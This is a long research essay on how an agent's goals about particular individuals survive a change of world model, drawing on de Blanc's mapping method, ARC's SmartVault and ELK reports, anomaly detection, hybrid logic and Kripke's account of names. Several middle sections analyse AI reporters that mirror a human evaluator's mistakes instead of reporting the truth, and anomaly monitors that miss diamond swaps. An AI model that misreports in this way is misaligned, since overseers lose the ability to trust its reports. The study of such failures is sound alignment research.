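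A newer group starts from laboratory practice. An electron in a cloud chamber and one in the Andromeda galaxy are plainly different electrons, and the group says the trouble came from treating the numerical labels in the equations as names. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their method allows infinitely many incompatible ways of dividing some pairs of electrons into individuals, and the identities of interacting particles usually still merge. *On the Relative Nature of Quantum Individuals* (2024) rejects the whole dispute, arguing that the puzzle arises only if one assumes that the theory is about particles.

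Goyal (2026), in *Identical Quantum Particles as Potential Parts*, takes a middle position. He starts from individual detections and considers two models of them, one with lasting particles and one with a single undivided system. Two electrons in separate traps are actual parts of the whole and can be followed. The two electrons in a helium atom exist only potentially until something strips both from the atom. He argues that identical particles lose the possibility of re-identification in principle, because they are exactly alike and quantum measurement disturbs what it measures. So an electron can remain the same individual over time in some circumstances but not in others.

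Suppose an agent's classical model named two electrons a and b, and its goal was to keep a in a particular trap. As long as the traps stay well apart, the agent can follow a in the quantum model too. If the electrons collide and separate again, a symmetrical map would give each electron a half share in the name "a". The agent's matrices would be the same whether or not particles are individuals, but the half would mean different things. In Bohm's theory, it represents ignorance about which electron is a, because one of them has a continuous path leading back to a. If particles are not individuals, there is no fact about which electron is a, so the goal no longer refers to anything, even though the agent can still count two electrons.

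Goals about Ann are less at risk, because they don't depend on which electrons she is made of. But *Non-individuality and experience* (2025) treats it as an open question how non-individuals can make up an individual. An agent whose new model contained only non-individuals would still have to identify Ann from how they are arranged.

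## What does the diamond-vault problem show about keeping track of one object?

De Blanc's agent translates a goal from its old model to its new one. Ten years later, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed a similar translation problem between an AI's model and a human's, with a single diamond to protect. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, they ask how to train an AI to report facts that it has worked out but that no camera shows. This problem is known as ELK. Their report, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is mainly about honesty and only touches on whether one object is the same as another. But the diamond presumably has an owner, who may care whether the stone in the vault is hers or one just like it.

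### The vault and its reporters

The diamond sits in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and machinery that only an AI can operate well. The AI relies on a trained model, the predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the AI carries out the actions whose footage looks best. Some series of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One of these might put a fake on the pedestal or feed the camera a false picture, and the predicted footage would look as good as any other.

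The predictor must represent the trick somewhere in its calculations to predict that footage correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so the reporter is trained on those and has to generalise to the rest.

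Two different reporters would do perfectly in training. To describe them, the ELK report assumes that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. A direct translator computes the human's variables from the predictor's. A human simulator computes what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions alone. If a robber fools the camera completely, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the people who supply the training answers make a mistake, the human simulator fits the data better because it makes the same mistake.

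A direct translator resembles de Blanc's φ. The AI's model corresponds to the new model and the human's to the old one, and both share the footage and the actions, just as de Blanc's models share fixed sensors and motors. However, the AI's and human's models exist side by side, instead of one replacing the other. Christiano and colleagues think this is mostly a difference of framing. A more important difference for the owner is that the reporter learns from labelled examples, which can contain information about one particular stone, whereas de Blanc's search uses only the structure of the models.

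### Searching every position

The ELK report gives an example of direct translation. The human's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. The reporter loops over the points, checks which of the human's options the diamond's coordinates fall under, and sets the human's variable to that option.

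This loop looks for any diamond rather than a particular one. If the predictor's model contains exactly one diamond, the one the loop finds is the right one. If there is one in the vault and another in the robber's pack, the loop sets the variable twice, and the answer depends on which point it checks last. If someone has burned the diamond and left glass in its place, the loop finds nothing and never sets the variable. The option "inside a robber's pack" is also difficult because a pack moves and has no fixed coordinates, so the loop would have to find the robber first.

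In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues concede that a single variable is too simple, since there isn't always a single diamond whose location is unknown. They note that Bayes nets can also describe more complex relationships. But suppose the human's net has one variable for the location of the owner's diamond and another for the location of a second diamond. The reporter then needs to know which diamond in the predictor's model corresponds to which variable, and the loop can't determine that.

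No function of what is at each point now, however clever, can tell whether the diamond on the pedestal is the original. Suppose a robber enters with a perfect copy and takes the original off the pedestal. He may leave the copy there and take the original away, or he may put the original back and leave with the copy. Either way there is a diamond on the pedestal and a diamond in his pack, so the contents of every point are the same. The correct answer to "Is it the same diamond?" is no in the first case and yes in the second, but a function can't give two answers for one input. The two interchangeable stones in their boxes had separate states in the new model, but a model that records only what is at each point has a single state for both of the robber's choices.

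The predictor could get around this if something else in its model differs, such as the robber's memory of which stone he put back, or if it keeps a record of the positions over time. Christiano and colleagues' most precise example includes such a record. It is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The predictor stores whole histories of the grid, while the human thinks in terms of objects with names such as "D", a pattern that moves diagonally. For example, the human asks where one particular D, at location (4, 10) at time 30, will be at time 34, and the answer is (5, 11).

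The translator they then define doesn't answer questions of that form. For simplicity, they limit it to giving the probability that a given location contains a given type of object at a given time. It adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which the right pattern of cells appears there at that time. If the D from (4, 10) crashed and another D reached (5, 11) at time 34, the translator would give the same answer as before. The histories contain the information needed to follow one D, but the translator isn't defined to use it.

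Christiano and colleagues say they cannot precisely specify the functions that a direct translator should apply, or even show that such functions exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's net and the human's both correspond to reality, and that a correct translation should go from one net to reality and from there to the other. For the owner's diamond, this means that her word and the AI's variables should refer to the same stone. This standard is sensible, but the reporter has access to reality only through the predictor.

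### Four things that could happen to the diamond

The table compares four events in which the camera shows an undisturbed diamond throughout, either because someone has tampered with the camera or because the change is too small to see. The questions are about the stone on the pedestal at the end. The "Loop" reporter searches every position and treats whatever diamond it finds as the owner's. If there are two diamonds, it checks the vault last.

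| Event | Is a diamond there? | Is the same diamond there? | Loop's answers | Human simulator's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robber swaps in a fake | No | No | No, no | Yes, yes |
| A robber swaps in an equally genuine diamond | Yes | No | Yes, yes | Yes, yes |
| Someone replaces the atoms one by one over many years | Yes | Disputed | Yes, yes | Yes, yes |
| Someone takes the diamond away and brings it back | Yes | Yes | Yes, yes | Yes, yes |

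The loop achieves ELK's goal when the stone is a fake, since the camera doesn't mislead it. But it gives the same answers for the other three events, although the owner has lost her diamond in one and still has it in another. The human simulator answers yes in every case. It is right about the returned diamond only by luck, and it would answer no if asked whether the diamond had ever left the vault.

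A direct translator that captured the human's concepts would match the two middle columns, except where the concept itself gives no clear answer. Christiano and colleagues deliberately exclude such cases. To show that a training method fails, they require a reporter that gives an unambiguously wrong answer to a straightforward question, even though the model contains the information needed to answer correctly. They call quickly swapping the diamond for a fake a central example of undetectable robbery, and replacing its atoms one by one a non-central example.

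They discuss replacing a chair, though not swapping the diamond for an equally genuine one. In their example, an AI models the world as constantly changing fields, and a person asks it whether this is the same chair she was sitting on a minute ago. If nothing has happened, the AI should answer yes, even if its model contains no lasting objects. If someone has replaced the chair with one chosen to look identical, it would be unambiguously wrong to answer that it is the same chair and nothing has happened to it. They make a similar point about a person who is kidnapped and replaced with a doppelganger. By that standard, a reporter also clearly fails if it answers "the same diamond" after a swap for a genuine duplicate.

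They find it more ambiguous whether the chair is the same if someone replaces it piece by piece within that minute, though it would still be wrong to answer that nothing has happened to it. They conclude that they don't much care whether such an object is the same, but they do care whether it looks the same for the ordinary reason. This works for the chair because a person who hears that a stranger has been swapping its parts can decide for herself what to call it, but it doesn't help an agent that has the goal of protecting that chair and must itself decide whether the chair is still the same one.

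### A reporter that accepts any diamond

The loop fits neither of the ELK report's two categories. It reads the predictor's model and ignores misleading camera footage, so it isn't a human simulator, but it isn't a correct direct translator either. It could still do perfectly in training if no training situation includes a genuine duplicate, because "a diamond is there" and "the same diamond is there" would then always have the same answer.

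Some of the remedies in the ELK report would favour the loop. Two of them penalise reporters for complexity and for heavy computation, in the hope that reading off an answer is simpler or faster than simulating a human. But tracking a particular stone through time takes more work than checking for diamond on the pedestal. If reporters of both kinds fit the training data, either penalty would probably select the kind that only checks the pedestal. This argument goes beyond what Christiano and colleagues discuss, and nobody has tested it.

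Better data could correct this mistake in simple cases. In one strategy from the ELK report, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then supplies the answers herself. She could swap in a genuine duplicate and record that the diamond is no longer the same one. The loop would then get that example wrong. Her label carries information about an individual that de Blanc's method cannot use. But Christiano and colleagues explain why operators' answers aren't enough to rule out a human simulator. A more sophisticated simulator could check for every trick that a person might think of, and so recognise all the swaps in the training data. It would fail only when the AI used a trick that no person understands.

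### ARC's objection to de Blanc

In another footnote, Christiano and colleagues object to de Blanc's proposal by considering a case where someone has tampered with the sensors so that the world looks to a human exactly like some other state. They argue that a criterion based on bisimulation does best by translating the tampered state to the state it looks like, because this reproduces the human's dynamics exactly. They want it translated to "a situation where the sensors look like" that state instead. They give no calculation, but one is easy to construct with de Blanc's score. This calculation and the extension to duplicates are new, and nobody else has checked them.

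Suppose the human's model has three states. In "safe", the diamond is on the pedestal. In "covered", the diamond is gone and a photograph of it hangs in front of the lens. In "empty", the diamond is gone and the camera shows a bare pedestal. There are two actions. Waiting changes nothing, and inspecting the camera removes any photograph, turning "covered" into "empty". The AI's model has the same three states and a fourth, "hacked", in which the diamond is gone but the camera keeps showing it even after an inspection. The AI translates each shared state to the human's state of the same name and has to choose a translation for "hacked".

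| Translation of "hacked" | What it implies about the diamond | Lowest total divergence |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | It is on the pedestal (false) | 4 bits |
| "Covered" | It is gone (true) | 6.9 bits |
| "Empty" | It is gone (true) | Infinite |

The false translation has the lowest loss, 4 bits, all of it round-trip loss from giving "safe" and "hacked" the same translation, with one bit for each state under each of the two actions. "Covered" does worse because the human's model predicts that an inspection will reveal a bare pedestal, while the AI's model predicts another picture of the diamond. "Empty" is impossible because, in the human's model, the camera would certainly show no diamond.

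The objection depends on a gap in the human's model. Suppose that model also had a "hacked" state, which an action could reach from "safe" and which had no way back. The correct translation would then score zero, and a map that swapped "safe" and "hacked" would score infinity. But people who understood the hack that well would have less need for the AI to report it. Christiano and colleagues say their objection probably wouldn't surprise de Blanc, who didn't claim that his method works in the worst case.

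The objection also holds for a genuine duplicate if the human's model has a single entry for the diamond, which is either in the vault or gone. Suppose that the camera works but the stone on the pedestal is a copy. The AI can translate the copy's state to "in the vault" for a few bits, just as it did with "hacked", while translating it to "gone" has an infinite total because the camera shows a diamond. This case is harder to fix than the original. A better sensor could expose a hacked camera or a piece of glass, but a duplicate that is a real diamond passes every test for being a diamond, and a perfect copy would have even the small flaws by which a jeweller might recognise the original.

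It doesn't hold in the same form if the human's model has separate entries for the original and the copy. If the stones behave alike and the robber can swap them in either direction, the right and wrong maps tie, as they did for the two stones in boxes.

The mistake also does less harm when the diamond has been swapped for a duplicate. Accepting the duplicate matters only to someone who wanted that particular stone, while translating "hacked" to "safe" lets down everyone who wanted a diamond in the vault.

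### Whether the diamond appears for the usual reason

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later turned to a method that seems better suited to the genuine duplicate. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes ARC's work from 2022, starts with a set of situations in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault. The method is to find an explanation of how the predictor's calculations produce this regularity, and then check whether the same explanation applies when the predictor later forecasts footage of an undisturbed diamond.

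For a predictor that models physics in detail, the usual explanation for the diamond appearing on camera might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames of video, the arrangement wasn't stable, so the explanation fails, even if the fake matches the diamond down to the position of each atom. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because forces return them to their positions after small disturbances. The swap is an enormous disturbance that someone engineered to leave the arrangement as it was. ARC suggests that a robber's action could plausibly be defined as "not stealing the diamond" if it leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason.

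This gets the genuine duplicate right, where the loop fails. But it would probably also raise an alarm over the diamond that someone took away and brought back. The owner has her own diamond, but the explanation doesn't apply because a person put it on the pedestal. The gradual replacement of atoms would probably raise an alarm too, because it doesn't normally happen to diamonds. It does happen to people, whose bodies constantly replace their material, so a method that learned what is normal for Ann would have to accept the same kind of replacement that it flags in the diamond.

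The method can also err in the other direction, because what counts as normal depends on the training situations. If a museum regularly replaces its diamond with an identical one while the original is on loan, replacement is one of the usual reasons a diamond appears on camera.

In ARC's simplest version of the calculation, there are N separate reasons why the diamond can appear safe, with probabilities p₁, …, p_N in the training set. The builders choose a small ε that is larger than the total probability of the bad reasons, such as tampering. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the training cases. In a new case, the method raises an alarm if at least one plausibly good set doesn't explain why the diamond appears safe.

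Suppose that in 98% of the training cases nobody touched the diamond, in 1% a cleaner took it out and returned it, and in 1% the cleaner returned an identical one. If ε is 2%, untouched diamonds alone form a plausibly good set, so the method flags both the return and the exchange. If ε is 0.5%, every plausibly good set has to include both, so the method accepts both. This would break ARC's rule if the owner counts exchanges as bad. No value of ε accepts the return and flags the exchange, because the method considers only how common each reason is, and these two are equally common. A richer method might separate them, but it would need some basis other than frequency for treating one as good.

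The Alignment Research Center identifies a related problem with its own method. If no one tried to rob the vault during training, the method may flag a clever new defence by the AI as readily as it flags tampering, even though the diamond is safe. One possible remedy is to add a pressure plate under the diamond and find where the causal histories of the plate's reading and the camera's reading meet. If the AI has defended the diamond, it still affects both readings in the usual way, whereas a robber who tampers with each sensor separately produces the expected readings without one diamond causing both.

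For the owner, this remedy could undo what the original method achieved. A genuine duplicate also presses on the plate and reflects light into the camera, so the two causal histories meet at a single stone on the pedestal. Nothing in the remedy seems to require that this be the original stone. A method that no longer takes into account how the diamond came to be safe may also overlook how this particular diamond came to be there. ARC has left the details of the remedy open, so a worked-out version might behave differently.

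One of ARC's proposed test cases comes close to a test of identity. A Game of Life grid has sensors at (25, 25) and (75, 75). In every training example where the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider, a small pattern that moves diagonally, has travelled from one to the other. The task is to distinguish this from a case where two different gliders hit the sensors 200 steps apart by coincidence. All gliders are alike, so recognising the pattern isn't enough. But a single glider is also the usual cause in training, so a success wouldn't show whether the method had detected that the glider was the same one or only that the cause was the usual one. Adding training examples in which pairs of gliders are common would separate these two possibilities.

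### A proof about honest answers

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues turned the informal worry about human simulators into theorems. They represent the world as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables that also includes an agent's decisions and the rewards it receives. The agent answers questions about the variables, and an answer is honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. An evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. An agent that has learned to give the evaluator's guess is an evaluation simulator, their generalisation of the human simulator.

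One theorem shows that, under some technical conditions, every agent that performs optimally is dishonest if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. The main impossibility theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. In that case, a training method that doesn't distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

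As long as the evaluator is right, an agent that maximises true answers and one that maximises agreement with the evaluator behave identically, so a training method based only on behaviour can't distinguish them. Their behaviour differs as soon as the evaluator is wrong. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce the second agent, the simulator, or even that this is likely. It also doesn't cover methods that use more than behaviour, such as those that examine the agent's internal calculations. That leaves room for the kind of solution Christiano and colleagues were looking for when they proposed penalties on complexity and computation.

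The theorems don't address whether a translation picks out the right individual. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers share one set of variables, that every variable has a unique name, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. They say this sets aside mismatches between the two sides' concepts, and they leave problems of reference to future work. Someone must therefore match "my diamond" to the right variable in the AI's model before applying the theorems to the owner's question.

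A more general lemma in the same paper does apply once that has happened. If two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere, a training method that favours neither may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one. "Keep a diamond in the vault" and "keep this diamond in the vault" are two such goals if training never includes a duplicate. An agent that learned the first might let a robber swap the diamond for another, then honestly report that there is a diamond on the pedestal.

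## What can names, histories and causal links add to the mapping?

De Blanc's search compares only transitions and sensor readings, so it can't tell Ann from a look-alike or the owner's diamond from a duplicate. An engineer could add information such as names, a record of the past, probabilities for who is who, or the causal history of a name. Each addition fixes some of the failures but requires a source for the extra information. The worked examples with stones and people are new, and nobody else has checked them.

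### Names that belong to a single state

Modal logic is a family of formal languages for describing states and the steps between them. It can express "the agent can reach a state where Ann is safe", but it can't refer to a particular state. Hybrid logic adds names for states. Areces, Blackburn and Marx, in *Hybrid Logics*, call these names nominals and require each one to be true at exactly one state in any model. Suppose the agent can reach a state named i where Ann is safe, and a state named i where Bea is safe. Because only one state has that name, the agent can reach a state where both women are safe. Without the name this wouldn't follow, because the women might be safe in different states.

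Nominals also make bisimulation stricter. If a nominal is true at one of two related states, it must be true at the other. When the language includes an operator for jumping to a named state, Areces and colleagues also require states with the same name to be related. *A Modular Bisimulation Characterisation for Fragments of Hybrid Logic* (Badia, Găină and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a relation that nominals rule out. It relates two states of one model to a single state of another, which ordinary bisimulation allows. But if a nominal is true at that single state and at only one of the two, the other can't be related to it.

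This breaks the tie between the two stones in their boxes. If i names "a left" in the old model and "c left" in the new one, those two states must match. "d left" then matches "b left", because neither has the name and a swap leads from each to the named state. De Blanc's score gives the same result if we treat the name as an extra sensor reading that occurs only in the named state. The score is still zero for the map that treats c as a, but it is now infinite for the map that treats d as a.

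A single name can rule out many maps. If the agent can rearrange ten interchangeable stones freely among ten boxes, 3,628,800 maps are tied. Naming one complete arrangement in both models leaves only one of them, because the dynamics determine how every other arrangement translates.

But someone had to put i on "c left". If they had put it on "d left", the other map would have scored perfectly instead. In hybrid logic, the placement of names is part of each model, and there is no method for checking that two models use a name for the same thing. De Blanc's first requirement, that φ shouldn't depend on labels, excludes names for this reason. Names can extend a correspondence from one state to millions, but the agent needs a correct link to start from.

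### Naming people instead of states

A nominal names a whole situation rather than a person in it. Naming one arrangement of the stones identifies every stone only because each has its own box. Suppose the old model records only people's places and health, and the named state has Ann and Bea both healthy and in the kitchen. Swapping the two women then leaves that state unchanged, so the symmetry remains and the maps still tie.

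One way to name people is to change what the points of the model stand for. *Description and/or Hybrid Logics* (Areces and de Rijke, 2000) shows that hybrid logics are closely connected to description logics, which are languages for facts about individuals, such as "Ann lives with Bea". If each point is a person, a nominal can name Ann, and a bisimulation has to match people with the same name. But the steps between points then stand for relations such as "lives with" instead of the passage of time, and an agent that protects Ann needs to represent both.

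Another way is to keep the states and add structure inside them. *Bisimilarity and refinement for hybrid(ised) logics* (2013) defines bisimulation for hybrid versions of several logics, including propositional logic. In the propositional case, matching states must satisfy the same sentences. Applying the same condition to richer sentences still wouldn't match individuals, because Putnam's reshuffling of individuals can leave every sentence's truth value unchanged.

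A full treatment would need a list of the individuals in each state and a rule for tracking each individual from one state to the next. Each pair of matching states would need a matching of individuals, and these matchings would have to agree over time. For example, if a matches c before a swap, a should still match c afterwards. De Blanc's matrices contain none of this. Even if an engineer added it, someone would still have to attach the name "Ann" to one of the new individuals.

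### Following a stone from a known moment

Moments are easier to name than people. In hybrid tense logic, the points are times, and a nominal can name one of them. Areces and colleagues describe an operator, ↓, that names the current point and another, @, that returns to it. An agent with fixed sensors and motors can keep a log of its readings and commands, and the log's timestamps mean the same in both models. So the two models share the name "9:00 this morning" without anyone matching their times by hand.

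Badia and colleagues build on a version of bisimulation with memory, which compares states together with lists of stored states. The current state must equal a stored state in one model exactly when it does in the other. One of their examples contrasts a cycle of two states with an endless chain in which every state looks the same. Ordinary bisimulation matches them, but if we name the current state and take two steps, we return to the named state in the cycle and reach a new state in the chain. The memory lets us express this difference but doesn't help an agent detect it, since a robot walking through identical rooms gets the same readings whether or not it is going in a circle.

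In the stones example, a log can supply what the robot lacks. Suppose that at 9:00 stone a has a red chalk mark, stone b has a blue one, and a sensor that detects the colour of the stone in the left box detects red. At 9:05 a jet of water washes off all the chalk, and the stones look alike afterwards. The agent swaps them three times and at 9:10 adopts a new model with stones c and d. Both models treat chalk as a changeable property, so de Blanc's score still can't determine which new stone is a.

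A map between states translates only the situation at 9:10, a clean stone in each box, while a map between trajectories translates the whole sequence of states since 9:00. When the agent runs its new model over the log, it finds two possible histories, one where c was the red stone and one where d was. In both, the red stone started on the left and changed boxes three times. The agent can therefore conclude that a is now on the right, even though it has no reason to prefer "a is c" to "a is d".

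Instead of storing whole trajectories, the agent can add to each new state a pointer that records which stone is a, and keep the pointer unchanged when the stones move.

| New state | Pointer | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| c left | a is c | a left |
| c left | a is d | b left |
| d left | a is c | b left |
| d left | a is d | a left |

If we exchange c and d everywhere, including in the pointer, the translations stay the same. The map therefore doesn't depend on the new model's labels, but it still gives a definite answer in every row. No map from the unmodified states could do both. The pointer gets its meaning from the log. De Blanc's score alone can't distinguish this map from one that ignores the pointer and always treats c as a, because both score 8 bits at best.

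Tracking gets less reliable over time if the equipment is unreliable. Suppose the colour reading is correct with probability q, and each swap command fails unnoticed with probability ε. After n commands, the probability that the agent still has the right stone is

½ · [1 + (2q − 1)(1 − 2ε)ⁿ].

With q = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, this is 0.79 after three commands, 0.64 after ten and 0.502 after fifty. The agent would need to see a distinguishing mark again before then. But it can return to the original log whenever it changes models, so translation errors don't build up over a hundred revisions.

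All this requires a log of raw readings, because a log written only in the old model's terms would need translating too. The new model must also have a rule for tracking objects from one moment to the next, and the individual must have affected the sensors. The diamond's owner could benefit if the log covers the robber's visit, but an agent with a goal about someone it has never observed has no moment from which to start tracking that person. If Ann divides into two people, tracking her forward leads to both.

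### Giving each match a probability

Engineers have long had to deal with gaps in logs. For example, two traffic cameras along a freeway may each record a white van, a few minutes apart, leaving it unclear whether it is the same van. Huang and Russell (1997), in *Object Identification in a Bayesian Context*, compute the probability that two observed objects are the same one, given a stream of observations of many objects. Pasula, Russell and colleagues, in *Tracking many objects with many sensors*, extend the analysis from two sensors to large numbers of them. The general problem of matching new observations to objects already being tracked is called data association.

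Data association is a case of identity uncertainty, which arises whenever it is unclear whether two observations or names belong to the same object. Russell and Pasula (2002), in *Identity Uncertainty*, mention infants' understanding that objects persist, and the Morning Star and the Evening Star, which both turned out to be names for Venus.

Pasula, Marthi and colleagues, in *Identity Uncertainty and Citation Matching*, deal with this by including in each possible world a mapping from names to objects, along with the objects and their properties. The agent assigns probabilities to these worlds, and so to the mappings. If the names come from the old model and the objects from the new one, each mapping is an object correspondence with a probability. For the two stones, this means keeping both exact maps.

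Their prior assumes that every object is equally likely to get a name. If there are n objects and k names, a grouping of the names into m distinct objects has the probability

n!/(n − m)! · 1/nᵏ.

With n objects, the chance that two names belong to the same one is 1/n. In a town of 10,000 people, an agent would therefore start with a 1 in 10,000 chance that "Ann" and "Bea" are the same woman, and evidence could raise it. BLOG, a programming language that Brian Milch and colleagues introduced in 2005, lets people write models of this kind without fixing the number of objects in advance. In one of their examples, someone draws a ball from an urn containing an unknown number of balls, notes its colour, puts it back and later wonders whether they have drawn the same one twice.

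Academic papers cite one another in many formats and with many mistakes. When Pasula and colleagues ran their experiment on citations, the search engine Citeseer listed more than 100 distinct AI textbooks by Russell and Norvig from around 1995, based on roughly 1,000 citations. The researchers wrote a probabilistic model of how authors' names and titles get abbreviated and misspelled. There are far too many ways to group the citations to check them all, so their program sampled groupings by repeatedly taking two groups, redistributing their members at random, and accepting or rejecting the result according to its probability.

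The test used four sets of 295 to 514 citations that people had already matched by hand. The paper's version of Citeseer's phrase matching, which merges similar citations step by step, recovered between 79% and 94% of the groups perfectly. The probabilistic model recovered between 93% and 97%.

These results are more than twenty years old, and the task was easier than matching people across a change of model, because every citation was text and the program could learn how titles get misspelled. An agent with two world models similarly needs a way to calculate how probable Ann's old record would be if she were a given object in the new model. If the record contains sensor readings, the new model can calculate this. If it contains only entries such as "health: good", the agent has to translate those first.

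### Why a list needs one joint match

Suppose the new model contains two women, P and Q, and the agent has old records for Ann and Bea. The table shows how probable each record would be under each match.

| Old record | If she is P | If she is Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Bea's | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If the agent chooses the best match for each name separately, it decides that Ann and Bea are both P. It would then guard one woman twice and ignore the other. The individual numbers are all correct, but the agent has not accounted for Ann and Bea being different people.

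A joint match compares complete assignments. If Ann is P and Bea is Q, the probability of both records is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, assuming the records are independent. If Ann is Q and Bea is P, it is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If the two assignments were equally likely beforehand, the second now has a probability of 0.48/0.57, or about 84%. So Ann is probably Q, even though her own record fits P better, because Bea's record fits Q very poorly.

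Pasula and colleagues criticise record linkage, the matching of entries in two databases, on similar grounds. Programs typically link the closest pairs first, so the result depends on the order of linking and may be inconsistent. In *Conditional Models of Identity Uncertainty with Application to Noun Coreference*, McCallum and Wellner (2004) likewise avoid assuming that each decision about a pair is independent of the others.

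A strict one-to-one rule would exclude too much, because two names sometimes belong to one person. The agent could instead give that possibility a prior of, for example, 1%, divided equally between "both are P" and "both are Q". With the figures in the table, the evidence raises this probability only to about 1.4%. If the log shows Ann in the kitchen and Bea in the garden at the same moment, the agent can rule out that they are the same person.

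The same dependence helps when the agent is tracking several people. If Ann and Bea pass through a dark hallway together, the agent may no longer know which of them went left. If it then sees either woman clearly, it can tell where both are. *The Identity Management Kalman Filter (IMKF)*, by Schumitsch, Thrun and colleagues, describes a tracking method for situations like this, which estimates where the objects are and keeps probabilities that link each track to a particular object.

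Perfect look-alikes still tie, because the two joint assignments then fit the records equally well.

### What learned models keep

These methods also need the new model to contain lasting objects, and a model that an AI learns for itself may not contain them. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, argues that a model's internal state needs to do different things for different uses, such as predicting the next image, dividing the world into persistent entities, or remembering things that are out of sight. A model can predict the next image but fail at the other two. It can also predict observations well while discarding distinctions that matter for reward.

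The merged model of the two stones is an extreme example, because it predicts every reading perfectly but no longer represents *a*. Training that rewards only prediction would give an AI no reason to distinguish the two stones.

Kim also restates a standard result that suggests a remedy. An agent has enough information to act optimally for any reward that depends on the hidden state of the world if it knows the world's rules and keeps an exact probability distribution over that state, given everything it has observed and done. A pointer to Ann could be part of the hidden state, but the agent would still need training that gave it a reason to maintain the pointer.

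Kim's argument is conceptual, but he recommends tests for memory that include hiding an object from view and returning to a place after a delay. These may not test for individuals, since a model could pass by recognising Ann's face each time she reappears. A better test would be to send two look-alikes behind a screen on visibly different paths and then ask the model which one came out on the left.

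### Kripke's account of names

So far the agent has looked for the person who best fits its records. In *Naming and Necessity*, based on lectures from 1970, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that what a name refers to generally depends instead on the name's history. He suggested that a name begins with something like a baptism, when someone points to a thing or describes it and names it. Other people pick up the name, intending to use it for the same thing, and pass it on. A later speaker refers to whatever was named at the start of this chain, even if most of what the speaker believes about it is false.

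His best-known example concerns Kurt Gödel, whom many people know only as the man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. If an unknown man called Schmidt had found the proof and Gödel had stolen it, the description would fit Schmidt, but people who say "Gödel" would still be talking about Gödel and would have a false belief about him.

An agent's counterpart of a baptism is the moment when it created the entry "Ann". Suppose a camera recorded a woman at the front door on a Monday, and the old model listed her as a red-haired nurse, but she was an accountant in a wig. If the agent searched for the best fit, it might choose a red-haired nurse across the street. Under a causal rule, it would instead go back to Monday's readings and look for the individual in the new model who produced them. This is the same procedure as following the red stone from 9:00, and Kripke's account gives a reason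 to think it finds the right person and not just a convenient one.

A name's causal chain can lead back to something the name no longer refers to. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a misunderstanding. An agent could make a similar mistake if it opened the entry "Ann" for Ann but then filled it with observations of Bea for ten years. The original baptism suggests that the entry refers to Ann, but nearly all the later readings come from Bea. If the owner read the entry every day and then wrote "protect Ann", it wouldn't be obvious which woman the instruction was about.

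Pasula and colleagues found that their program wrongly put citations that shared the same unlikely mistakes in a separate group. Authors copy references from one another, so a repeated mistake is often evidence of copying, not of a second book. Pasula and colleagues suggest recording which citation was copied from which. An agent that keeps a similar record for its entries would know which beliefs about Ann come from observation and which it copied from an earlier entry.

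Causal contact also does not settle what kind of thing a name refers to, which philosophers call the qua problem. Monday's readings came from Ann, but also from her coat, her face and the cells of her skin, and the new model may list all of these as objects. The agent therefore has to know that "Ann" names a person. This is knowledge about a kind of thing, which is easier to carry over than knowledge about an individual. A workable method might use general patterns to find the people in the new model, then use the log to find which of them is Ann.

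### Colthurst's point about evidence

Colthurst thought that an agent might not need to search for φ, because the evidence for a new model usually supplies the map. His example is special relativity, which changed the range of possible relative velocities from all numbers to those between −c and c, where c is the speed of light. The theory also included rules for combining velocities and for how acceleration changes them, so a physicist who learned it didn't have to work out the translation from scratch.

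The evidence that leads an agent to adopt a new model often links individuals in the old model to individuals in the new one. Suppose the agent adopts a model with viruses because a blood test on Ann gave a surprising result. Since the sample came from Ann, the evidence connects her to one of the virus carriers in the new model. Similarly, the astronomers who found that the Morning Star and the Evening Star are one planet were tracking those two lights, so their discovery was about those lights in particular.

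The evidence has to involve the individual. If the agent learns about viruses from a textbook, it learns how infection works in people generally, but not which of its new objects is Ann. Relativity is a favourable example because its translation concerns velocities, which are quantities rather than particular things.

### A new model with no record of the old one

A harder case is a household robot whose owner replaces its software overnight. A company trained the new model on recordings from other homes. The owner copies over the old model's matrices and the goal "protect Ann", but not the log.

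Colthurst's suggestion helps the robot very little here. No evidence from this house forced the change. The company's recordings might show how the old idea of a person relates to the new one, but they can't show who Ann is because they never included her.

On Kripke's account, the name in the goal file still refers to Ann because the file's history leads back to her. The robot could therefore be wrong about who she is. But it can't trace that history without the log, so the fact that the name refers to her doesn't help the robot find her.

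In the stone example, a is in fact in the right box after the three swaps. The last column of the table gives the probability that the agent can assign to this, which depends on what survives. Both models keep a rule for following a stone.

| What survives the change | Probability that a is on the right |
|---|---|
| Both models' matrices only | 0.5 |
| Matrices, and the old model's accurate belief at the moment of the change | 1 |
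| The same belief, followed by an unknown number of unrecorded swaps | 0.5 |
| Matrices and an accurate log from 9:00 | 1 |
| Matrices and a log from the unreliable sensor and swaps | 0.79 |

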